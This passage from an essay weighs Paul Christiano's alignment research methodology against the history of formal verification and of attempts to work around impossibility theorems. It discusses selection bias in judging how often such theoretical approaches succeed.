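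Formal proof is appealing when failure is unacceptable because it can rule out errors, such as a division by zero in an A340's software, without risking a crash. But the Astrée group tuned its analyser on a program that had already run for ten years without a run-time error. Christiano looks for failures on paper before they happen, but he doesn't expect to end with a proof. In *My research methodology*, he hopes at best for convincing arguments and several years in which people try to find a failure story and can't. He expects later experiments to reveal further problems, and those experiments would themselves have to be safe.

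### People remember the successes

Partial synchrony, differential privacy and single-peaked preferences are famous because they worked. A survey of famous responses to impossibility theorems will therefore make success look more common than it is.

Other attempts to get around impossibility theorems by weakening their requirements were less successful. Weakening Arrow's transitivity requirement produced only oligarchies, which were of little use. In distributed computing, agreement remained impossible when *k* processes might crash, even when the processes were allowed to reach up to *k* different decisions instead of one.

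Christiano bases his optimism on a broader claim. In almost all of theoretical computer science and mathematics, he writes in *My research methodology*, it is surprisingly often possible either to solve a problem or to get a clear picture of why one can't. The claim covers impossibility proofs as well as solutions, so it doesn't depend on remembering only the successes. Researchers still don't know whether NP-complete problems have fast algorithms, but even there they have learned a good deal about why the question is hard to settle.

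The claim is subject to selection bias, because theorists tend to work on problems they can state precisely and have some hope of solving. Christiano acknowledges that his imprecise problem statement is a major reason to be more sceptical in this case. He also gives perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights are coming and that only empirical work will matter. His second victory condition, an account of why alignment is impossible, would not produce an aligned AI.

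A fairer estimate would start with a list of impossibility theorems that nobody had selected for the success of later work, such as the hundred or so proofs that Lynch collected in 1989. For each theorem, researchers would need to find out whether designers later achieved a weaker version of the goal, how long that took, and whether the result still served the original purpose.
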